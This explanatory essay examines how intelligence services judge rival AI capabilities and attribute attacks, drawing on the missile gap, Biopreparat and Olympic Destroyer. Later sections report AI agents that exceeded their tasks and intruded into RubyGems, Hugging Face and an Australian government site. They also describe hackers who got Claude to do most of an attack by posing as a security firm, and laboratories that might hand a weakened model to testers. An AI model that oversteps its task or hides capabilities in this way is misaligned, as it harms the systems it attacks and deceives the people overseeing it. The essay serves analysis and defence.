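Some evidence did point to a small force. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more missile tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August the Soviet Union had run only 15, and the panel concluded that this was not a crash programme. CIA analysts calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers, perhaps 500,000, but found no sign of them. In spring 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the main test range.

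The Air Force replied that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. This was reasonable at first, because American U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. But the Air Force could have made the same argument however many empty sites the agencies found. Parkinson and Potter also observe that the armed services' dissents supported their own short-term interests. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues more generally that organisational interests influence which indicators observers find credible, though she writes about a rival's intentions rather than its weapons.

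The first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. In June U.S. intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, although the Army and Navy thought there were only "a few". That summer, satellite photographs of missile bases under construction showed analysts what to look for, and the analysts found nothing at many of the suspected sites.

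In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, explains the change. The agencies by then had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and the upper figure allowed for bases they had missed. They also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union had 91. The Air Force had expected about 250.

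The satellites solved the problem because an intercontinental missile needs a large launch site, and analysts could say how much of the country they had searched. An AI model has no equivalent of a launch site, so a similar search could expose a false claim about the number of copies but not a false claim about what each copy can do.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. In 1973 and 1974 its leaders set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprise. Davis (1999) estimates in *Nuclear blindness* that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its peak. Civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any of its 52 sites. That was enough for a cover story, because growing bacteria for vaccines takes similar equipment to growing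 them for weapons.

The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The first reports reached the West that October through a Russian émigré newspaper, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring, which they had not known were important, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound.

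In March 1980 the agencies judged it highly probable that the compound still had an active weapons programme. The Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records that the State Department disagreed. The department accepted that the accident involved biological weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the compound was still producing such weapons.

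Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted the American explanation and later defended the Soviet one. He changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, the study he and his colleagues published in 1994, shows that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching downwind from the military compound. Soviet officials couldn't change where the victims had been, so they could only keep investigators away, which they did for 13 years.

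Western governments had therefore found one suspicious compound but did not know the scale of the system behind it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Davis blames this failure partly on what he calls nuclear blindness. After the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks and lost experts because they believed only nuclear weapons really mattered.

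Britain and the United States protested to Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme in May 1990. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that senior officials decided to continue the cover-up. One member of the leadership sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. A foreign intelligence service that had intercepted Gorbachev's private conversations might therefore have heard him repeat a falsehood in good faith. The same could happen with AI if a laboratory or ministry misled its own head of government.

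British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In 1992 a second senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), defected and provided further details, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

Even the defectors could describe their laboratories far better than the leadership's reasons for wanting the weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that Biopreparat's staff, including its managers, lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions. A government that has just discovered a real secret programme can also overestimate it, and Western experts disagree about what this one achieved. Davis wrote that missiles with plague warheads were available for launch before 1985, and named the SS-18 as one of the types mentioned.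 A later history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg says that nobody ever completed or tested a system for delivering biological weapons with the SS-18.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas also describe how, in the late 1960s, the United States fed Moscow false hints that it had a secret biological weapons programme. The bluff may have backfired by strengthening a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped their biological weapons work, and so encouraging the Soviet programme.

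### How a state could deceive others about AI

A state could exaggerate a real AI system, as Khrushchev did with his missiles, or hide one inside a civilian industry, as the Soviet Union hid biological weapons work inside Biopreparat. The table lists six methods it might use.

| Deception | What it would cost | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | A few specialists, or repeated attempts until one succeeds | New problems that the visitors choose, many at once |
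| Selected scores | The price of running extra tests | Private tests by an outside assessor |
| Understated compute | Nothing to declare, but a lot to hide the chips | Cooling, power and chip purchases at the laboratory's sites |
| Planted documents | Little to write, more to deliver through a trusted channel | Payments, deliveries and staff moves that should match |
| Forged recordings | Very little | Evidence of where the speakers were and how the recording travelled |
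| Weakened model offered for testing | Some retraining, or the use of an older model | Work by the laboratory that the tested model cannot reproduce |

A developer could stage a demonstration cheaply by running a model repeatedly and deleting the failures. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, each costing up to about $1,200. At that rate, one recorded success would cost at most about $12,000 on average. The developer could also have human experts secretly supply the answers. Visitors can make that much harder by bringing 200 new problems and asking for all the answers within an hour, because a hidden team would be too slow.

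A developer can make its model look better than it is without lying, by publishing only the scores that favor it. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning any particular test. If a developer runs 40 tests, its model will win about 20, and publishing only those can make the model appear to lead everywhere.

A laboratory might understate its compute to hide smuggled chips or to make its methods look more efficient. Analysts can compare the compute it declares with the cooling equipment at its data centre, but only if they know which data centre it used. They should also check what a declared figure covers, such as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, before they accuse anyone of lying.

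Planted documents are more convincing when they refer to real things. If a forged plan describes a secret training run at a publicly known data centre, the building's existence is not evidence that the plan is real. Analysts need to find something that would exist only if the plan were real, such as a payment to a supplier whose accounts the forger does not control. To fake that, the forger would need an accomplice or would have to make a real purchase, and the more such details analysts check, the closer the cost of the deception comes to the cost of the project.

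A forged recording can sound perfect, so investigators may learn more by checking whether the conversation could have taken place than by studying the sound. If a minister was on an aeroplane at the time of the supposed conversation, the recording is fake. An authentic recording can also mislead, because officials who know a foreign service is listening to their telephones can act out a conversation for it.

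Presenting a weakened model is probably the hardest of the six deceptions to expose. Retraining may bring out an ability hidden in the weights, but if the laboratory hands over an older model and withholds its latest, no test of the older model will reveal the newer one. This is also easier than staging a breakthrough, because a laboratory needs a capable system or capable people to solve problems that a visitor has chosen, but needs neither to fail a test.

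### What the chance of a bluff does to a report

Suppose a foreign official reports watching the rival's system do a research team's work. Analysts put the probability of receiving this report at 0.5 if the claim is true. If it is false, they put the probability of receiving it through honest error or company exaggeration at 0.05. The likelihood ratio is ten, so the report raises a prior of 2 per cent to about 17 per cent, as in the earlier example.

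Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival without the system would stage the demonstration, and that the report would then be certain to arrive. In the other 80 per cent of cases the old figure of 0.05 still applies:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.5 ÷ 0.24, or about 2.1, and the report raises the estimate only to about 4 per cent. Among 1,000 governments in this position, 20 would face a rival with the system, and ten of those would receive the report. Of the other 980, about 39 would receive it through error or exaggeration and 196 because the rival is bluffing. The claim would therefore be true for ten of the roughly 245 governments that receive the report.

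A second report might make the claim less likely. If the system is real and the two reports are independent, the chance of receiving both is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If it isn't real, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.20, because a rival that is bluffing would make sure both arrived. The ratio of these chances falls to about 1.2, and the estimate drops to 2.5 per cent. Without the possibility of a bluff, the two reports would have raised it to 67 per cent. Few rivals could control what foreigners hear so completely, but analysts should still be wary when evidence of a secret project arrives easily and from every source.

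Analysts need a basis for the 20 per cent. They can look at whether the rival has bluffed before and whether it would gain from a bluff now. They should also consider whether a rival with a real system would want anyone to see it. If it would rather hide the system, the 0.5 is too high and the report is even weaker evidence.

### When suspicion hides the truth

Analysts who expect deception can dismiss true reports. With the same figures, if they put the chance of staging above about 47 per cent, they would consider the report more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Each honest witness who came forward would then lower their estimate that the claim is true. People tend to see what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, and an analyst who has recently been fooled may be too quick to suspect a bluff.

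Meselson had reason to doubt the American account of Sverdlovsk. In the same period, the United States accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he was associated with helped show that the charge was unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton suggest that this probably strengthened his doubts about the anthrax claim, which came from the same agencies. The agencies were wrong about yellow rain but right that the anthrax had come from the compound. The Reagan administration's broader accusations about Soviet biological weapons understated the programme.

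A claim of deception should be testable. Someone who thinks a rival is staging its success should say who is staging it, what resources that would take and which signs of the staging should be visible. Someone who thinks a rival is hiding a system should say where its chips, staff or results might turn up, and become less confident that the system exists if a good search finds none of them. The US Air Force never accepted such a test for the Soviet missile bases that it believed existed but that had not been found.

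Analysts can also agree in advance on evidence that would convince them despite the risk of a bluff. For example, the rival's system might solve new problems that the visitors have brought. Analysts might put the chance of this at 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.005 if it is false, even for a rival determined to bluff. The likelihood ratio would be 100, so that one result would raise the 2 per cent prior to 67 per cent.

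## Attribution: who carried out an operation and who ordered it

A state that can fake evidence about its own AI can also fake evidence about who attacked another country's AI. Suppose an American laboratory discovers that someone has copied the trained parameters of its best model to a server in Singapore. The server's address is a lead, but it doesn't show who copied the files, because anyone with a credit card could have rented the server.

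### From a machine to a government

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. A fourth level, for the organisation, is useful because a hacker may work for an army unit, a company or nobody.

| Level | Question | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers did the attack come from? | Network addresses, server rental records | Attackers rent or hijack servers in other countries |
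| Operator | Who was at the keyboard? | Reused names and email addresses, working hours, language, mistakes | Attackers can borrow names and change their hours |
| Organisation | Whom did the operator work for? | Tools and servers shared between operations, choice of targets, informants | Groups copy each other's tools |
| State direction | Did a government order the operation? | Intercepted orders, payments, human sources | A government may benefit from something it didn't order |

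Attackers often reuse servers and code to save money, which lets investigators connect one operation to another. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, give the example of Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote both, because the programs shared important modules that were not widely available. But investigators learn almost nothing from finding the same free hacking tool in two operations.

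Working hours can suggest where the operators live. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they pointed out that activity on the officers' servers dropped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. Rid and Buchanan warn that such patterns are easy to fake. Even a genuine pattern points only to a time zone, and Taipei, Singapore and Perth keep the same time as Shanghai.

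Investigators can sometimes identify the organisation behind an operation through one careless person. In 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike was tracking a hacker who called himself "cpyy", and a researcher used registration records to connect the name to Chen Ping. The researcher then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder labelled "office" contained pictures of military hats and of a Shanghai building that the researcher identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Other security firms are more sceptical of this kind of research, and a careful attacker could invent such a person.

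State direction is usually the hardest level to establish, because attack code rarely reveals a motive. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to a few local Shia activists and assume that Iran gave the orders, though nothing connects the activists to Tehran. A government might order an operation, pay for it, buy the stolen data afterwards, or know about it and do nothing. Cantil notes in *Honing cyber attribution* that states can hide their role by delegating the work to people outside government.

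Intelligence agencies have an advantage here because they can use evidence from outside the computers. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had been taking data from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators added intercepts and human sources to the digital evidence, and checked old aerial and satellite images to see whether suspected buildings had recently acquired communications equipment. This additional evidence allowed them to attribute the operation, known as Moonlight Maze, to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

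ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution sorts evidence into five categories: the attacker's habits, infrastructure, malware and intent, and information from outside sources. It also advises analysts to judge the country, the group and the individual separately, so that strong evidence for one does not inflate confidence in another. With the stolen model, a service might be nearly certain about the server, fairly sure of the hacking group and only guessing about the ministry.

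### Olympic Destroyer and the forged clue

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware called Olympic Destroyer wiped data from thousands of computers that supported the Games. It shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi, and visitors couldn't print their tickets. Within days, researchers began to link the malware to various countries. An investigation by the Moscow-based security firm Kaspersky, *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, describes most of the clues.

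| Clue | Suspect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code similar to that of known Chinese groups | China | Attackers can share or copy code |
| A file-wiping routine like one used by Lazarus, a North Korean group | North Korea | The routine is simple |
| A build record identical to one in Lazarus malware | North Korea | Someone had forged it |
| Methods of deleting backups like those in NotPetya, a Russian attack of 2017 | Russia | Security blogs had already published them |
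| Two online services that a Russian-speaking group had used | Russia | Anyone could buy them with bitcoin |

The build record looked like the best evidence. Microsoft's standard tools for making Windows programs leave a small hidden record in each program, called a Rich header, which lists the tools' versions and how many components each produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiping module exactly matched one from Lazarus and none from any other file Kaspersky knew of.

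But some of Kaspersky's researchers were suspicious, partly because North Korea had no obvious motive and its leader's sister was at the opening ceremony. The malware also protected some of its code with the password "123", while Lazarus normally used passwords of more than 30 characters.

The researchers therefore checked the header against the rest of the file, as they explained on Securelist. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s. But the module referred to a system file that did not exist then, and its start-up code was of a kind that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Someone must have copied the header from Lazarus. Kaspersky also found a second version of the module with a genuine header. It was timestamped about an hour and 40 minutes after the attack began, so the attackers had probably made it in a hurry and forgotten to forge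 the header.

Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* quotes a Kaspersky researcher as having "100% confidence" that Lazarus was not responsible. That goes slightly too far, because Lazarus could have forged its own fingerprint badly to look framed, a possibility Kaspersky raised in its own article but considered unlikely. Discovering the forgery discredited the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify anyone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* still called the culprit "an open question" in March 2018.

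The hackers' infrastructure provided better evidence. *Meet GRU Unit 74455* (2019) describes how a researcher called Matonis found that the hackers behind the Olympics attack had used the same infrastructure against Ukrainian targets nearly a year earlier. He reasoned that only Russia would have attacked both. This clue was harder to fake than a header, which a forger could copy in minutes, because planting it would have meant attacking Ukraine long before the Games.

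On 19 October 2020 the United States announced charges against six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) names two of them as developers of parts of Olympic Destroyer and gives the motive as retaliation for a doping ban that stopped Russian athletes from competing under their flag. No court had tested the charges, but they cover all four levels. Britain's cyber security agency also blamed the GRU with "high confidence", according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

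Two weak clues had pointed to the right country from the beginning. But an analyst who blamed Russia because of the resemblance to NotPetya would have been right for a poor reason, and might have been wrong the next time. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published five days after the attack, was more cautious. It named no culprit and suggested that the jumble of similarities might itself be deliberate.

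### Being sure and being able to prove it

The United States may have known who was responsible much sooner. A few weeks after the attack, the Washington Post cited two anonymous American officials who blamed Russian military spies. Kaspersky's researchers complained, fairly, that such articles "contain no verifiable information". The officials appear to have been right, but outsiders had no way to tell whether the claim rested on good intelligence or a guess.

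ODNI's guide defines levels of confidence in terms similar to a court's. High confidence means that the evidence puts the conclusion beyond a reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing. Low confidence means that more than half of the evidence points one way but important gaps remain. These levels describe the evidence analysts have seen, which can include material they will never publish, such as an intercepted telephone call.

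Agencies have good reason to keep such evidence secret. If the United States published an order intercepted from a foreign general's telephone, he would stop using it. In October 2016 the American agencies announced that they were confident Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* points out that the statement gave no evidence. According to Edwards (2017), experts doubted the American claim that North Korea had attacked Sony in 2014 until more evidence emerged.

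Governments may release a lot of detail without proving who was responsible. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* finds that official attributions always describe the operation, often with its targets and dates. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers listed the victims and what the hackers took, but Rid and Buchanan found less forensic detail in it than in the security firm Mandiant's report on the same unit, published 15 months earlier.

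Rid and Buchanan favour releasing more evidence, because it makes the accuser more credible, lets outsiders improve the analysis and helps other potential victims defend themselves. The forged header supports their case. Anyone with a copy of the malware could repeat Kaspersky's test, so it didn't matter much whether they trusted a Russian company. A government that could not publish its best evidence about a stolen AI model could still publish the evidence that others can check, and show the rest to allies in private.

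Time may be the tighter limit. The public case against Unit 74455 took two years and eight months, but a head of government who believes a rival has stolen a decisive AI system may want to respond within days.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts. The hackers got Claude to help by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

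Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that it was Chinese and state-sponsored. An AI developer can see things that the victim of an attack normally can't, such as how the operators registered their accounts, where they connected from and what they told the model to do. These records could be excellent evidence about the operators, and perhaps about their employer. They are less likely to include an order from a ministry, unless an operator pasted one into the conversation.

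The public report did not explain how Anthropic had reached its conclusion about the Chinese state. Several researchers criticised it for omitting the network addresses and file fingerprints that security firms usually publish so that others can search their own systems. The hackers had relied mainly on freely available tools, so there was little distinctive code to compare with earlier attacks. Outsiders could test whether Claude was capable of such work, but they could not independently check who had been giving it instructions.

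Chinese officials rejected the accusation. Their denial should hardly change anyone's estimate, because Beijing would have denied the operation whether or not it was responsible.

The choice of targets fits espionage, and Anthropic may well be right that a state sponsored the operation. But readers outside the company have to take its word for that inference. "State-sponsored" is also a loose term. It could describe intelligence officers following orders or a private contractor hoping to sell what it found, and a government deciding whether to retaliate would need to know which.

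### The distillation campaigns

The other main accusation against China concerns distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had been getting around its restrictions.

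Anthropic's totals work out at fewer than 700 exchanges per account. One likely reason the users spread them so widely is that a single account asking 13 million questions would be easy to spot. Anthropic said that it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, help from other firms. Some of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. The same kind of personal link led CrowdStrike to the building in Shanghai, and it is good evidence about a company if the details are genuine.

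The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September through the NSA, CISA and FBI, which are responsible for signals intelligence, civilian cyber security and federal law enforcement. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also described a grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", that disguise where requests come from.

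Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the warning signs that the agencies want American companies to look for, including accounts in use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once and groups of accounts with coordinated activity. These patterns show that somebody is using a model heavily and automatically. A legitimate business that leaves AI agents running overnight could produce round-the-clock use, and a reseller with thousands of ordinary customers could produce all three signs. Investigators need other evidence, such as a payment or a staff member's details, to identify the company responsible.

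The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". If they used "likely" as American intelligence analysts do, it means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. They don't give a basis for this claim in the passages that make it. More importantly, they claim only that the government likely knew, not that it gave orders. A government can know that its companies are breaking a foreign firm's terms of use and see no reason to stop them.

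American law can treat the theft of a trade secret as economic espionage without proof that a government ordered it. The thief need only have intended or known that the theft would benefit a foreign government (Eichensehr, 2020). Prosecutors would still have to show that a model's answers to a paying user count as a trade secret. A president considering retaliation against Beijing should want evidence of more than a benefit to the Chinese government.

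Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. They say DeepSeek used 12 American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released the original versions of both by January 2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out that August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions, such as V3.1, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they gave. They could be right that DeepSeek copied American models on a large scale, but the list doesn't show how much it had copied before R1 alarmed investors.

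Among the accused companies, Moonshot has denied distillation, and DeepSeek has acknowledged only that its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's defence is hard to dismiss entirely, because people post chatbots' answers all over the internet. A Chinese model that occasionally calls itself ChatGPT could have learned to do so from public web pages.

An American company could collect better evidence by putting distinctive mistakes in its answers. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers that are less useful for training. If a company gave one group of accounts a set of unusual mistakes that it had published nowhere else, and a Chinese model later repeated them, the company would have strong evidence linking those accounts to the model's developer. It would also need to rule out that a reseller had passed the answers on to somebody else.

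The evidence is therefore strongest for the companies' involvement. Anthropic described how it identified three of them, and the agencies added three more. Nobody has publicly shown that Beijing directed the campaigns, and the agencies did not say that it had.

### What copying reveals about capability

CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said distillation campaigns "threaten to close the gap" with American companies, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, which suggests the companies would struggle without it. Both claims may be true, but they would support different estimates of what a Chinese laboratory can do by itself.

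Companies often copy because they are behind. A laboratory with a much better secret system would have little reason to collect answers from a weaker public one, so evidence of distillation should slightly reduce the estimated probability that it has made a breakthrough. Suppose the chance that a laboratory would distil American models is 40 per cent if it has secretly overtaken the Americans and 90 per cent if it has not. Discovering distillation would then lower the estimated probability of a breakthrough from 2 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

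The 40 per cent is above zero because copying is so cheap. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a good American model in 2025, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. Even a leading laboratory might pay that to improve its model's legal writing or customer service. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. At these prices, buying the data would have added only a few per cent. The figure omits a much larger sum, which American companies spent building the models that wrote the answers.

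The number of tokens is a poor guide to how much a company gained. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, but a small amount of good material can matter a great deal in the final stages of training. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a mid-sized Alibaba model solved 47 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition after training by trial and error, and 73 per cent when trained instead on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The agencies' claim about the importance of distillation is therefore plausible, though the "sheer scale" they cite doesn't establish it.

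Dates can help to distinguish the abilities a company copied from those it developed itself. The agencies say that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5 only near the end of K3's training, to improve a model that must already have been strong.

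The agencies' claim that distillation is essential can also be tested. If it is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies block more accounts, especially in the skills the distillers were trying to copy. If the gap stays the same, Chinese developers either didn't need the data or have found another way to get it. Export controls are tightening at the same time, so a wider gap alone would not show which measure had worked.

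Other kinds of interference support different conclusions. A rival that steals a model's parameters gains that model's abilities as soon as it can run the model, even if its own researchers are weak. A rival that steals chip designs is probably short of chips. The GTG-1002 hackers may have chosen Claude because they thought it was better than any Chinese model available in September 2025, or because traffic to an American service would attract less attention. Their success was evidence of what Claude could do, but it gave analysts very little information about China's own models.

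### What a company gains and loses by naming a state

An operation may stop, at least for a while, after a company names the state behind it. After Mandiant published its report on a Chinese army unit in February 2013, the unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160 days. The operators of a Spanish-language spying campaign shut it down within an hour of Kaspersky's report in 2014, even though Kaspersky had not named a country.

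The accuser may also face retaliation. A flood of traffic from China nearly overwhelmed Mandiant's websites in the month after its report. A company with customers or factories in the accused country could lose them. Anthropic had less to lose because it already barred Chinese users from its models.

Security firms sell their ability to identify attackers, so an impressive report is good advertising and a mistake is embarrassing. Microsoft had to withdraw a claim about Olympic Destroyer within days, though the claim concerned the malware's methods rather than who was behind it. An AI company has other interests as well. Customers may think better of it if the hackers who misused its product worked for a powerful state than if they were amateurs. Accusing Chinese rivals of copying gives Washington a reason to restrict them. A public accusation also reminds customers that the company can examine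 what they type, and it may teach the next attacker how to avoid detection.

This makes independent checking more valuable, though it doesn't make an accusation false. A company that can't publish its evidence could let a government agency or a competing security firm examine it and report whether they agree. The company could also state its confidence separately for each level of attribution. Anthropic might have had overwhelming evidence that the GTG-1002 operators were in China and much less about who employed them, but it used a single "high confidence" rating for both.

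## When the attacker may be an AI agent that nobody directed

An AI agent is a system that carries out a long task by using software tools itself. In the GTG-1002 operation, people chose the targets and an agent did most of the hacking. An agent can also break into a system that nobody told it to attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government website. Nobody had ordered that intrusion, so investigators who asked only which government or gang had ordered it could not have found the right answer.

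### Directed, misused or acting beyond its task

A state can direct an agent, as Anthropic believes happened in GTG-1002, and a criminal can misuse one. Wilkinolls (2026), writing for the security firm CyberCX, describes JADEPUFFER, an operation in which an agent carried out several stages of an intrusion and an extortion attempt against a database. The security company Sysdig, which reported the case, thinks it is the first documented ransomware attack by an agent.

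An agent can also go beyond its task by attacking a system to achieve a harmless goal that its developer or user gave it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) lists over-optimisation, ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the factors that make this more likely.

| What happened | Who chose the target | Example | Best evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state directed the agent | Government operators | GTG-1002, if Anthropic is right | Orders, payments, the operators' instructions |
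| A criminal misused the agent | The criminal | JADEPUFFER | Account records, ransom demands |
| The agent went beyond its task | No person | The Australian breach | The task it received and a log of its steps |

The victim may see much the same thing in all three cases. JADEPUFFER's agent diagnosed its own failures and changed its approach, but an agent pursuing a harmless task can do that too, so persistence and skill don't show whether anybody wanted the attack. Some of the clues that help investigators catch human hackers, such as regular working hours and personal photos posted online, are also missing. Investigators can also go wrong by inferring a motive from the targets, since a runaway agent's choice of targets follows from its task and not from anyone's interests.

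The categories can overlap. A state might tell an agent to map a rival's power network, and the agent might switch part of it off. The state would have ordered the intrusion but not the blackout, and the victim would need to know both facts before it chose a response.

Leaving the runaway agent off the list of suspects can distort the whole calculation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investigators put the chance that a state was behind an intrusion at 50 per cent, a criminal at 45 and a runaway agent at 5. They then discover that the intruder went to great trouble to collect documents that were already public. They think a state or a criminal would do this 2 per cent of the time, and a runaway agent with a research task 30 per cent of the time:

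state: 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010
criminal: 0.45 × 0.02 = 0.009
runaway agent: 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015

The runaway agent is now the most likely explanation, at about 44 per cent. Investigators who had considered only states and criminals would have put the chance that a state was responsible at 53 per cent.

### Three incidents of 2026

In three incidents that involved OpenAI's agents, the victims waited between about a week and four months to learn who was responsible.

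| Victim | Attack | Attribution | Days between | Suspected meanwhile | Evidence that settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | From 11 May | 11 September | 123 | A human planner | Overlap with a known OpenAI case, then OpenAI's confirmation |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 | Someone using an unknown model | Matching records at both companies |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States) | 10 September | 83 | Nobody, because no one had noticed | OpenAI's own records |

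RubyGems is a public registry of shared code for the Ruby programming language. On 11 May a monitoring tool flagged more than 120 malicious packages there, and many more followed. Infosecurity Magazine put the total in the thousands, while *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from the security firm Mend.io, counted tens of thousands. Some of the packages collected documents that British local councils had already published. The attackers also tried to steal users' access keys, which a criminal might well want.

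Mend.io, which had an engineer working on the response, assumed that a person was in charge. It thought the targeting was too consistent to be opportunistic and concluded, "Someone planned this." But it couldn't say why anyone would want the documents. The consistency was also weaker evidence of a plan than it seemed, because many copies of one model will behave alike when working on similar tasks.

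On 11 September the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety group, attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or as their author, and the code appeared to be AI-written. Each clue is weak evidence alone because it is easy to fake. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was more persuaded by similarities to an attack on a German wiki that OpenAI had already acknowledged. The agents in the two cases had accessed 49 of the same files, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily. Researchers published the wiki case only in September, so anyone imitating it in May would have had to discover it independently. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, and a company has little reason to claim an attack it didn't carry out.

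Willison suggested that OpenAI may have stayed silent earlier because it had failed to find the attack in its own records, or because it knew and had not told RubyGems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* supports the first explanation. It cites two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI's employees realised their agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective found out. If that is right, an official who had asked OpenAI about RubyGems in June would have received an honest but mistaken denial.

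Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had better information from the start. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that autonomous agents had carried out the intrusion. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but did not know which model the agents used. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose user had bypassed its restrictions or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both assumed an outside attacker, and the company reported the incident to law enforcement.

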